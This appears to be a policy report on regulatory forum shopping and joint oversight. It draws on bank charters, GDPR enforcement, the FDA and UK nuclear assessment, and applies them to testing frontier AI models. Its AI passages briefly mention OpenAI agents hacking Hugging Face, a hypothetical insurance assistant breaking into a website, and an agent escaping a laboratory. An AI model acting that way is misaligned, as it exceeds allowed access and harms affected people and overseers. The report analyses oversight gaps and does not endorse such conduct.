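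The difference affected how banks behaved. After a federal inspection, banks held more capital and admitted to more bad loans. States whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the government money they received in the financial crisis. The link with failures and repayment is weaker evidence than the finding on ratings, because states differ in many other ways. Banks on which the two examiners disagreed more were also more likely to fail later, but this might be because banks that are hard to understand both divide examiners and fail more often. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) wrote only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

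The economists found no sign that state examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job. Local hardship explained more of the gap between state and federal ratings. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher. A state official who forces a bank to cut lending in a recession sees the results nearby. States that spent more on training examiners were closer to the federal standard.

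More new banks opened in, or moved to, states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts. Forum shopping would produce this pattern, but so might a booming state economy. Before the rotation began, state and federal regulators both oversaw each bank in every period. After they started taking turns, banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Rotation reduced paperwork, but it halved the time each bank spent under the stricter examiner. A front door that passed each case to a single regulator in rotation would carry the same risk.

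### Countrywide moves to a gentler office

In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, announced that it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that Countrywide said it was switching to have "a single primary regulator" instead of two. Firms also like a single front door because it is simpler, which is a legitimate reason.

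Others suspected that Countrywide wanted a more lenient regulator. A thrift executive told American Banker that the OTS was "a little more relaxed" than the other agencies. Six weeks earlier, the federal banking agencies had issued joint guidelines on unconventional mortgages, and people in the industry expected the OTS to apply them least strictly. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, the OCC had been scrutinising Countrywide's property appraisals more closely. The Federal Reserve had criticised a type of loan that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

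Countrywide applied to move to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) on 6 December 2006, and the OTS approved the move on 5 March 2007. The OTS's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) records that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sent comments. But the OTS made the decision, and it gained income and influence by taking on the firm. UPI (2008) reported that the banks the OTS regulated paid for it through fees, and that it competed with other regulators for the largest firms.

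Washington Mutual, the largest institution under the OTS, paid fees that made up 12 to 15% of the agency's budget, according to Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, for a Senate hearing on bank regulators. The director of the OTS called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. OTS examiners criticised the bank's lending year after year, but the agency took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed. The fees may not be the only reason. The examiner in charge said in 2005 that he found it hard to do more than nag while the bank was not losing money.

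Countrywide's move is a clear case of a firm changing overseer, but it is weak evidence that forum shopping caused the crisis. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had overseen the firm during most of the boom, and the market for its riskiest kind of mortgage began to collapse in July 2007, four months after the switch. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reached a similarly mixed judgement. It condemned a system in which firms could pick their regulators as "a race to the weakest supervisor", but in the next paragraph it concluded that regulators had plenty of power and chose not to use it.

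Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *Developments in Banking Law* (2011) explains that supervision of federal thrifts passed to the OCC, of state thrifts to the FDIC, and of the companies that own thrifts to the Federal Reserve. The transfer took place on 21 July 2011 (OCC, 2011). The change removed one lenient regulator, but banks can still choose between a state and a national charter.

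Section 612 of the same Act restricts the choice itself. A bank under a formal enforcement order generally cannot switch between a state and a federal charter unless the new supervisor sends the old one a plan for fixing the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and CSBS's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) adds that when a bank does move, its ratings and its list of required corrections move with it. The old supervisor must also warn the new one about any investigation likely to lead to an order soon. Most changes of charter fall outside the ban, so a healthy bank can still move to save money, but a bank in trouble has much less to gain by switching.

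### One lead authority for data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave companies a single front door to a regulator with enforcement powers. Under its "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. Google, Apple and Meta have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for much of the tech industry.

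A company could use this rule to choose a lenient regulator, since it decides where to put its headquarters, though many American technology companies settled in Ireland long before the GDPR, for reasons that included tax. The GDPR also limits how much a lenient lead authority can help a company. The lead investigates and drafts a decision, then sends the draft to the other authorities whose residents the case affects, and they may object. If the lead does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, decides the disputed points, and the lead must change its decision to match.

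The WhatsApp case shows how this works. The DPC opened its inquiry in December 2018 and concluded that WhatsApp had not told people clearly enough how it used and shared their data. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other authorities objected, some of them to the size of the fine (BIIA; Buckley gives the same range). The dispute went to the EDPB on 3 June 2021 (Data Protection Commission, 2022). On 28 July the EDPB told the DPC to increase the fine and to change some of its findings and the time WhatsApp had to comply. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed.

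Two later cases against Meta had the same outcome. In January 2023 the DPC fined the company €210 million over the legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook. Its draft had proposed €28 million to €36 million. The EDPB had also rejected the DPC's view that Meta could rely on its contract with users as that legal basis. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Its draft had ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but had included no fine.

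These cases exaggerate the typical gap between Ireland and the other authorities, because only the most disputed drafts reach the EDPB. But they show that the other authorities could remove most of the benefit a company might get from a lenient lead authority. A small country that hosts a large company is also not necessarily lenient. Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, and TechHQ's *Why did the EU issue a €225 million GDPR fine to Whatsapp?* notes that Luxembourg's authority fined the company €746 million in July 2021, a record at the time and more than three times the WhatsApp fine.

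The right to object did much less to reduce delay, because other regulators can't object until the lead authority has written a draft. The WhatsApp dispute took 30 months to reach the EDPB, which then spent 55 days on it. Other regulators complained that the DPC took too long over technology companies and fined them too little (Gadgets 360). A company trying to avoid strict regulation could gain more from a slow authority than from a lenient one, because it can keep using the data until the decision arrives.

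The EU responded with a second regulation on how authorities must handle cross-border cases. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 26 November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). It sets common tests for whether authorities must take up a complaint and gives both sides a right to be heard. Authorities will have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases and a 12-month limit for simple ones (Eubelius, *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*). A complex case could therefore take 27 months, only three fewer than WhatsApp's 30. The rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson), so it won't be clear whether authorities meet the deadlines until 2028 or later.

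### Assign the lead and let others object

Both histories suggest that the law behind a front door should assign the lead regulator by a fact the firm can't easily change, let the other regulators object to the lead's decision, and have somebody else settle the dispute. Countrywide could choose its lead, and the regulators that lost oversight of it could only comment. WhatsApp's location determined its lead, and eight other authorities forced a larger fine.

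Washington Mutual is the hardest test of the right to object because a second regulator, the FDIC, already insured the bank's deposits and could rate it independently. But from 2006 the OTS kept FDIC staff out of its examinations. It also refused them access to the bank's data and loan files, and for months would not give the FDIC's examiner a desk at the bank. The FDIC finally lowered the bank's rating on its own authority on 18 September 2008, a week before the bank closed. A right to object is of little use without a right to see the evidence. Section 612 tries to provide some of that access by requiring the old supervisor to share its files, and in the GDPR reform the European Parliament asked for a common electronic file that other authorities could consult before objecting (European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*).

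Firms also don't always choose the more lenient regulator. In 2006, the year Countrywide announced its move, Citigroup moved $174 billion of assets from two thrifts into its national bank, and Capital One announced it would shift most of its retail banking into a national bank too. Agarwal and colleagues point out that large banks tend to prefer national charters because these spare them dealing with many states. Some firms care more about having a single, competent regulator than a lenient one. This weakens the case for banning choice outright and supports the milder approach of section 612, which blocks a move only when there is a reason to suspect it.

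An assigned lead can also be unfair to a firm. A bank that faces a hostile or incompetent supervisor can leave under a charter system, but a company in that position under the GDPR can only go to court. Assignment also doesn't make regulators agree. In the American rotation, examiners were assigned by the calendar, and the ratings still differed. European medicines regulation gives companies some say, since a company can propose the lead for some shared assessments, but it cannot stop other countries from objecting.

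### Where frontier developers can choose today

Few regulators have power over frontier models, so developers cannot choose between regulators as American banks can, but they can choose where to release a model. In the EU, the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer would gain nothing by moving its office from Dublin to Paris. It can escape those rules only by staying off the European market, or postpone them by launching there late. The British business secretary's worry about losing access to foreign models arises because developers can make the same choice about Britain.

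Moving headquarters within the United States would probably achieve little either. New York's act, for example, covers models that developers deploy in the state, wherever they built them. A developer that dislikes state law can instead ask Congress to override it, as the administration proposed in March 2026. Firmer legal protection against state laws was also one reason outsiders gave for Countrywide's switch to a thrift charter, according to American Banker. A federal law that displaced the states' rules would give every developer such protection without any having to move. Its supporters could fairly argue that one national rule is easier to follow than several. But if that rule were weaker than the states' rules, developers would have obtained the most lenient overseer by lobbying.

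Developers have the most freedom over testing. AISI and CAISI both depend on consent, so a developer can decide which of them sees a model first, for how long, and whether it sees the model at all. A company that expected awkward findings from one could give it three days and the other three weeks. Neither institute collects fees from the companies, but the need for access may influence them in a similar way. An institute that loses access to new models loses much of its purpose, and its staff know which companies can withdraw it. There is no evidence that either institute has softened a finding to keep access. An institute's approval is also worth less to a developer than a charter was to Countrywide, because no institute can permit or forbid a release. Approval would be worth more if governments began to accept one institute's tests as proof that a model was safe enough to sell.

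The American findings also show that state examiners were most lenient when their own economies were doing badly. A government whose growth or tax revenue depends on a few AI companies may be similarly tempted to go easy on them, while a government that only buys the models has less to lose by being strict. If so, a scheme in which each country's institute tests its own companies' models would be stronger if at least one foreign institute could check the results.

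The White House, not the developers, asked for the 17-day pause in AISI's access in September 2026, so the pause was not forum shopping. But it shows that there is no settled rule about who tests first for developers to follow or evade.

### Data that would reveal shopping

Moves are the easiest thing to record. For each developer, researchers could list every change of headquarters, every release delayed or withheld in a particular country and every change in the access it gives an institute, then compare the dates with those of adverse findings, new rules and investigations. If a developer usually gives an institute a month with each model and, after a critical report, cuts this to a week, that is a warning sign. One such case proves little, because the company might have been in a hurry for other reasons. A pattern across several companies would be much stronger evidence.

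A developer might launch in Europe three months late because of the AI Act, or because it had not finished translating the product. To distinguish these causes, researchers could compare delays for models the rules cover with delays for the same company's products that fall outside them. If only the covered models started to arrive late after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the rules are the likely cause.

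Measuring strictness would take an experiment like the American rotation. Two institutes could agree to test the same models separately, toss a coin for who goes first, and write down their findings before comparing them. Suppose that when only one institute reported a fault, it was the stricter one 62% of the time, the same split as in the bank downgrades. The institutes would need about 130 such disagreements to have a good chance of telling this apart from luck. AISI had tested just over 30 models by April 2026, so one verdict per model would not be enough. Comparing results test by test would produce far more disagreements, though several about the same model would be weaker evidence than the same number about different models.

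Nobody outside the companies and institutes can collect most of this information today. Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes how long it had with each model, which version it received or whether the developer had switched off the safeguards for testing. An annual table of those facts that named each company would show whether any developer was giving one institute noticeably less access than the other.

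## Which gaps in frontier AI oversight can advice close?

Publishing access times would show how developers treat the institutes, but it would not let an institute insist on seeing a model. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of that power as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. An advice service could help with the gaps that exist partly because officials lack information or don't work together, but it cannot close those that exist because nobody has the legal power to act.

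### The committee's ten gaps

The committee chose the gaps in the table. The causes, and the judgements about whether advice can close each gap, are inferences from the powers British bodies hold today.

| Gap | Main cause | Could an advice service narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Poor coordination, and no decision by ministers | Partly: regulators could agree a draft |
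| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | Missing legal power | No |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Missing information, and no power to demand it | Partly: where developers consent |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Missing legal power | No |
| 5. No evidence of safety before release | Missing legal power | Partly: by helping customers ask for it |
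| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Missing legal power, and poor coordination | Partly: for incidents that firms must already report |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt a release | Missing legal power | No |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Missing legal power | No |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Missing legal rights | Very little |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Missing legal rights | Very little |

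Advice could narrow four of the ten to some degree, but it would not close any of them.

The clearest gaps that advice cannot close are officials' lack of power to require access to models and to halt a release. If a developer refuses to show AISI a model, officials can explain why they want to see it, but the developer can still refuse.

Advice also has little effect on what happens inside a company. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked which reporting requirements covered incidents such as the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. An advice service could have helped beforehand only if OpenAI had known it had a problem and chosen to ask British officials about it.

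A developer unsure whether to publish a model's parameters might welcome a confidential talk with AISI. But the MPs worry most about open-weight models from Chinese developers, who have little reason to consult a British body first. Advice could reach the British companies that adopt these models, which the MPs expect to spread quickly because they are cheap. That would help with the consequences of a release but would not affect the decision to release.

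The first of the four doubtful gaps, the missing definitions of harm, is partly technical. Suppose AISI finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory step from 5% to 20%. Officials from several bodies could agree on how to measure and describe that increase, but the MPs want ministers to decide whether 20% is too high. The officials could draft a definition together for ministers to approve or reject, but no developer would have to follow it until ministers approved it.

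Verification depends partly on how many people can do it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help build up British firms that check AI systems for clients. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that meet requirements AISI helped to write. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate first. More testers would make it easier to check products already on sale, but a certified firm would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, as AISI does now.

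Customers could also press developers for evidence of safety. Officials at a joint service could tell a hospital what to ask for before it connects a model to patient records, such as error rates on medical letters and the results of attempts to extract confidential text. If most large buyers asked the same questions, a developer would have a commercial reason to answer them. This works for risks that the buyer bears, but a hospital has much less reason to pay to find out whether the model would help a stranger plan an attack elsewhere.

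Incident reporting is the gap a front door could narrow most, because some reporting duties already exist. If the insurance assistant broke into an insurer's website and exposed customers' records, the insurer would normally have to tell the ICO within 72 hours, and a financial firm might also have to report to the FCA. A front door could take one report and send it to both. But an agent that escaped from a laboratory without touching anybody's personal data might trigger neither duty. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October, it planned to compare the protections described in its evidence on companies' safety testing and incident reporting with those in the new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

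Advice for companies does almost nothing for the people they harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists the difficulty of tracing the cause of a harm, the lack of an effective remedy and uncertain liability among the problems with existing law. Officials could tell an injured person where to complain but could not settle whether the developer, the seller or the user should pay. Advice would also do little for whistleblowers. On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had left over safety concerns. A helpline could tell such people which public body to contact but could not protect them from losing their jobs.

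### Uses of AI that have no regulator of their own

The committee's list concerns frontier models. Other gaps lie between sectors, where nobody is responsible for monitoring how people use a model, which may not be a frontier model. Witnesses have told Parliament that recruitment and much of public administration have no regulator of their own.

If a company selling software that ranks job applicants had applied to the DRCF's Hub, the ICO could have advised it on applicants' personal data. Ofcom and the FCA would usually have had nothing to add, and no member could have advised on discrimination law, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. A question about discrimination and data protection might not have qualified, because the Hub accepted only questions that fell within the remits of at least two of its four members.

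Discrimination law still applies to hiring software, but enforcing it often depends on rejected applicants bringing claims. Suppose the software lets through 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Sixty women have wrongly lost a place, but none of the 760 rejected women can tell whether she is one of the 60. She may not know that software ranked her. An inspector with the figures for both groups would notice the difference in minutes, but no regulator routinely inspects employers' hiring as the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals.

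The DRCF could invite the equality regulator to join, which would improve the advice but not create an inspector. A joint service could at least count the questions that none of its members could answer. If 40 recruitment companies asked about discrimination in a year and got no useful reply, that count would give Parliament better evidence of the gap than witnesses' opinions.

In public administration, the government both uses AI and would have to restrain it. Citizens can complain to the ICO about their data or challenge a decision in court, but nobody supervises the use of AI across benefits, immigration and tax as the FCA does in finance.

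Personal AI agents will make this more pressing. An agent might enter the wrong savings figure in someone's benefit claim, so that the person receives too much money and later has to repay it. The claimant, the agent's maker and the benefits office could each blame one of the others. Loosemore (2026) argues in *Latest Agentic Score* that the rules for such cases should not be a by-product of rules for shopping, because public services are universal and their decisions can be consequential. He points out that people using public services are not the main concern of the DRCF's members, and he knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on the issue.

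The government could narrow this gap without regulating developers. It runs the services, so it can set terms for the agents that use them, such as requiring an agent to identify itself and the claimant to confirm each figure. Checking that agents comply would require new technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI research ways to identify agents and trace their actions.

The human rights committee's proposed oversight body would cover the entire AI supply chain, so it might reach recruitment and public services as well as frontier developers. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026 and had not appeared by 17 November.

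### How AISI gets to see unreleased models

Advice could narrow four of the gaps, but its value depends on whether developers take part. The best British evidence on participation comes from AISI, because it has asked developers for access to their models since 2023 without the power to require it.

Companies and governments reached an understanding about testing before release at the AI safety summit in November 2023. But in May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed concern at suggestions that the new institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, according to a notice on Wired-Gov. The committee also called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

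The government has declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. In reply to a written question from January 2026, the AI minister said the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament.

AISI has nevertheless achieved a great deal by consent. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 and found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That month Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos for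 safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The tests may have taken longer than six days, because AISI may have had the model before the announcement.

In June a minister told the Lords that AISI had also been able to test Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two later Anthropic models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records a peer saying in the same debate that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer would obviously rather learn of such a weakness from a friendly government than from an attacker.

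AISI's access to models became less reliable in September. On 25 September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold models from AISI because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

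The White House may not have been the only obstacle. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. If the first refusal came before the White House's request, Anthropic had another reason for it.

The administration had withdrawn its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. AISI therefore needs the developers' goodwill and, in practice, at least the US government's tolerance.

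Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A developer can get an outside opinion on its model elsewhere, and the British government may hear nothing about the result.

MPs have also had some trouble getting a meeting with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), which has since added innovation and science to its name, wrote to AISI's director on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI gave evidence on 13 October. Earlier in the same session, MPs had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with AISI.

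### Big companies and the regulators' invitation

Most applicants to the DRCF's pilot were small or very small firms, so a letter from the four DRCF regulators is a better guide to how frontier developers behave. The regulators sent it on 16 November 2026 to the Chancellor, the culture secretary, the business secretary and the AI minister. It concerned personal AI agents, which act on a consumer's behalf. According to DRCF (2026), the regulators wanted to set out what they expected of companies bringing these products to market.

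The regulators told ministers that some firms had come to them early and been constructive, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore quotes this warning and names Meta's Muse as an example of the products concerned. He thinks the warning applies to all the big technology companies.

The companies already had an invitation, because the DRCF had been asking for views on AI agents since October 2025. The regulators also have enforcement powers, and two weeks earlier they had issued a reminder that existing law covers these agents.

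The complaint could describe two problems. A company might have consulted the ICO in spring but the FCA only a week before launch, because it did not realise that financial law applied. A single front door would fix that, because one message would reach all four regulators. Another company might have told nobody until its product was ready, because it did not want officials to suggest changes. A front door would not help there, because that company already knew whom to call. The quoted passage does not give the number of companies in each position, so it only partly supports the case for a front door.

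### Does AISI get access because it cannot punish anyone?

Supporters of the voluntary system think it does. They would expect a letter like the DRCF's, because the DRCF's members can fine companies and AISI cannot. If they are right, the government might lose the early access it has now by giving AISI enforcement powers or placing it behind the same door as the regulators.

The record supports part of this. AISI saw Mythos before any other government body outside the US, while regulators with far more power complained that companies came to them late. But AISI asks to test a model for security flaws, which the developer also wants to find, whereas the regulators ask about a consumer product and might require changes that cost money. Developers might be just as slow to discuss an agent's sales terms with a body that had no power to fine them.

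AISI's lack of enforcement powers also cannot by itself explain why it does so well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Japan's institute cannot punish developers either, yet it did not receive Mythos. AISI had more to offer, including a large technical staff and a record of finding faults. If developers come to AISI for its skill, modest legal powers might not drive them away.

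AISI's lack of powers does not guarantee it access either. Developers apparently turned it down in its first months, when it was newest and least threatening, and Anthropic declined twice within a month in 2026. The MPs' objection is also about more than access, because a company that lets AISI in can still ignore what it finds.

Regulators with enforcement powers do get some results. Ten AI developers changed their data practices after dealing with the ICO (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers*). This is different from getting a company to hand over an unreleased model, but AI developers do not simply avoid an authority that can fine them.

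Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have new capabilities whose risks nobody understands well, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Microsoft may also benefit from a rule that binds its rivals, because a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. Still, its proposal is evidence against the idea that every developer would avoid a compulsory test. It doesn't address the business secretary's fear that a British law would make the country lose access to foreign models, because Microsoft may want such a law in the United States and still object to one in Britain.

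On this evidence, developers will readily use a voluntary service when it offers expert testing they could not easily buy. They are less likely to use one that only explains the law. They may be more cautious if the service is also linked to enforcers, depending partly on the rules for passing on test findings.

### A record of requests and refusals

Much of this uncertainty exists because the public knows how many models AISI has tested but not how many it asked to test. If AISI tested 30 models after asking for 33, voluntary access works well, but if it asked for 60, developers turned down half of its requests.

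Counting the refusals understates their importance, because a developer may be most reluctant to share the model it is most worried about. Suppose AISI asked for 40 models, tested 30 and found a dangerous fault in three. If four of the ten it didn't test had one too, AISI would have tested three-quarters of the models but found fewer than half of the dangerous ones. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but under a voluntary system they still choose which models to submit for testing.

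AISI already has most of the information for a useful public record, which would list access times and each request, with its date, the company and the model version AISI asked for. For each refusal, it would include the reason and whether the company or its government had objected. It would also include each serious disagreement between AISI and the company about safety, and whether the company changed the model as a result.

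If ministers worry that a list of requests would reveal unreleased products, they could publish each entry after the model's release, or after a year if the company never releases it. If they fear that naming a company that refused would make others less willing to talk, they could begin by giving the names to a parliamentary committee in private. MPs could also ask the developers directly, since four have already appeared before the committee.

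The case for voluntary access would be much stronger if refusals were rare and unrelated to a model's capabilities. If the record showed that companies refused more often after AISI had criticised them, or withheld their most capable models, it would support the MPs who want a legal right of access. The DRCF's members could publish a similar count for personal agents, showing how many developers launched one in Britain and how many weeks before launch each had contacted each regulator.

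The EU offers the most direct test of whether enforcement powers deter developers from sharing models early. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to fine the same companies that voluntarily show their models to AISI. For each new model, researchers could compare when each body first got access and which version it received. If the AI Office sees models as early as AISI does, enforcement powers are probably not the obstacle that supporters of the voluntary system fear. If it consistently sees them later, that fear has some support. Britain has a smaller market, though, so it could not count on the same treatment as the EU.

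## Joint decisions with a named lead regulator and a deadline

The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market without another authority's agreement. Regulators that share responsibility for a product can rarely act alone, and in the DRCF's pilot four of them were slow to agree even on advice. American medicine and British nuclear power have older arrangements in which several bodies examine one product and reach a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 60 days to name a lead reviewer for a product that combines a drug with a device. Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators assess reactor designs together, and their assessments have taken between four and ten years.

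### Who reviews a device that delivers a drug?

Some stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open, also release a drug that stops the artery narrowing again. The FDA has separate centres for drugs, for devices and for biological products such as vaccines. The maker of a drug-releasing stent needs to know which centre will lead its review, because a new drug usually needs clinical trials, while many devices can go on sale if they closely resemble one already on the market.

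Congress created the Office of Combination Products (OCP) in 2002 to settle such questions. The office assigns each product to a lead centre and oversees the timing of the review, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2024 fiscal year. The centres still review the products.

OCP chooses the lead by the product's "primary mode of action", the action that contributes most to its therapeutic effect. A drug-releasing stent works mainly by holding the artery open, so the device centre leads. A prefilled syringe works mainly through the drug it contains, so the drug centre leads. If it is unclear which action contributes most, OCP looks for a centre that already handles combination products with similar safety questions. If there is none, it picks the centre with the most relevant expertise.

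A company that is unsure which centre should lead can send OCP a formal request of up to 15 pages. The rule reproduced by FindLaw requires the company to recommend a lead centre. OCP must decide within 60 days of accepting the request as complete. If it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation takes effect, according to RAPS's *International Combination Products*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff. The company still has to convince that centre that the product is safe and works.

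OCP's decision binds the FDA, which can change it without the company's consent only for public health reasons backed by scientific evidence. Most companies prefer to ask informally, because they can discuss the product with officials and send more than 15 pages. In the 2024 fiscal year, OCP gave 39 informal answers and 11 formal ones. But RAPS points out that the FDA can change its mind about informal advice.

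### Quick assignments and late consultations

OCP met the deadline for all 11 formal decisions that year. The median decision took the full 60 days allowed, so at least six of the 11 companies got their answer on the last day. Officials seem to plan their work around the deadline, which is some evidence that a penalty for missing it has an effect.

The 60 days don't start until OCP accepts the request, so companies can wait longer than the record suggests. OCP received 48 formal requests in the year and turned back 34 of them for lack of information. The FDA doesn't report how long those companies took to get a request accepted. A strict deadline gives any authority, including OCP, an incentive to call applications incomplete.

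The FDA hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to assess the whole process. Its *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020) covered three formal requests, which took 64 or 65 days from arrival to decision, and 46 informal ones, which took 1 to 348 days. Officials had to ask for more information on 57% of the informal requests. Some companies had been reluctant to supply facts that might count against the centre they wanted. This is a mild form of forum shopping, and OCP can resist it by refusing to start counting days towards its deadline until it has the information.

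Once a centre has the lead, it consults the others. The FDA counted 1,162 consultations on combination products in the 2024 fiscal year, and in 704 of them the drug centre asked the device centre for help. These consultations are much slower than the assignment of a lead centre. Eastern Research Group examined 86 requests from the drug centre and found that the device centre had answered only 34% by the date requested. The drug centre had sent some requests late or to the wrong team, and sometimes set unreasonably short deadlines. Staff in the device centre also struggled to open the drug centre's databases. Some companies complained that the device experts' comments reached them shortly before an important meeting, or after it.

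Even so, the consultancy called the process "fundamentally sound", and drug reviewers were generally happy with the quality of the answers. That is an improvement on 2014, when companies told an industry survey that the centres communicated badly with each other and caused confusion and delay, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. The FDA investigated, and between 2016 and 2018 it rewrote its consultation procedures, which dated from 2004, according to the National Law Review.

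The two reviews used different questions and respondents, so comparing them can't show how much the rewrite helped. Neither measured how often two centres would have judged the same product differently. Eastern Research Group measured timing and asked staff and companies for their opinions, which is good evidence on speed but weak evidence on consistency.

### How Britain assesses a reactor design

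The UK's Generic Design Assessment lets a company find out whether its nuclear reactor design is acceptable before anyone chooses a site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines waste, discharges and other environmental effects. Natural Resources Wales takes part for Wales. The process is voluntary. The energy department has to ask the regulators to begin, as it did in September 2026 for a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

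The regulators may still decline. They won't assess a design so unfinished that their inspectors would end up helping to design it, as ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) explains. The same guidance sets out three steps:

- Step 1 takes about 12 months. The regulators and the company agree what the assessment will cover and when, and the company identifies where it falls short of British expectations.
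- Step 2 takes another 12 months. The regulators look for "showstoppers", meaning problems serious enough to rule the design out.
- Step 3 takes about 24 months. The regulators examine samples of the detailed evidence. ONR alone normally covers 22 technical topics, from chemistry to human error.

ONR calls these times indicative. Four designs have completed all the steps the regulators required at the time. The UK EPR took from 2007 to 2012, and the UK ABWR from 2013 to 2017. The AP1000 took ten years, including a pause of several years. The UK HPR1000 took five years from the start of Step 1, according to the developer's own account, *The GDA process*. For Rolls-Royce's small reactor, ONR planned on 57 months, ending in December 2026.

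At the end, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a separate Statement of Design Acceptability. A company can also stop early. The American company Holtec did so in March 2026, when its small reactor received a statement at the end of Step 2, according to the Environment Agency's *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment* (2026). Stopping early gives buyers less assurance, because the regulators have not yet examined the design in detail.

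Even with these documents, an operator still needs a site licence from ONR, environmental permits and planning consent before it can build a reactor. But the documents lower the risk that regulators will find a serious fault in the design after the operator has paid for a site. The reactor's maker pays ONR's costs, but it cannot take its design to a rival British regulator, so the fees don't give ONR the same reason to be lenient that fees gave the Office of Thrift Supervision.

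The regulators now want to finish an assessment in two years, partly by making more use of work that foreign regulators have already done. In *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations*, ONR promises new instructions for companies in spring 2027, so there is no track record yet to show whether two years is realistic.

### The case for a single nuclear decision-maker

In 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. Fingleton (2025) argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that a nuclear project needs approval from several bodies, any one of which can hold it up, and that nobody has the authority to settle disputes between them. A defence project may face as many as six regulators, whose demands occasionally cannot all be met at once.

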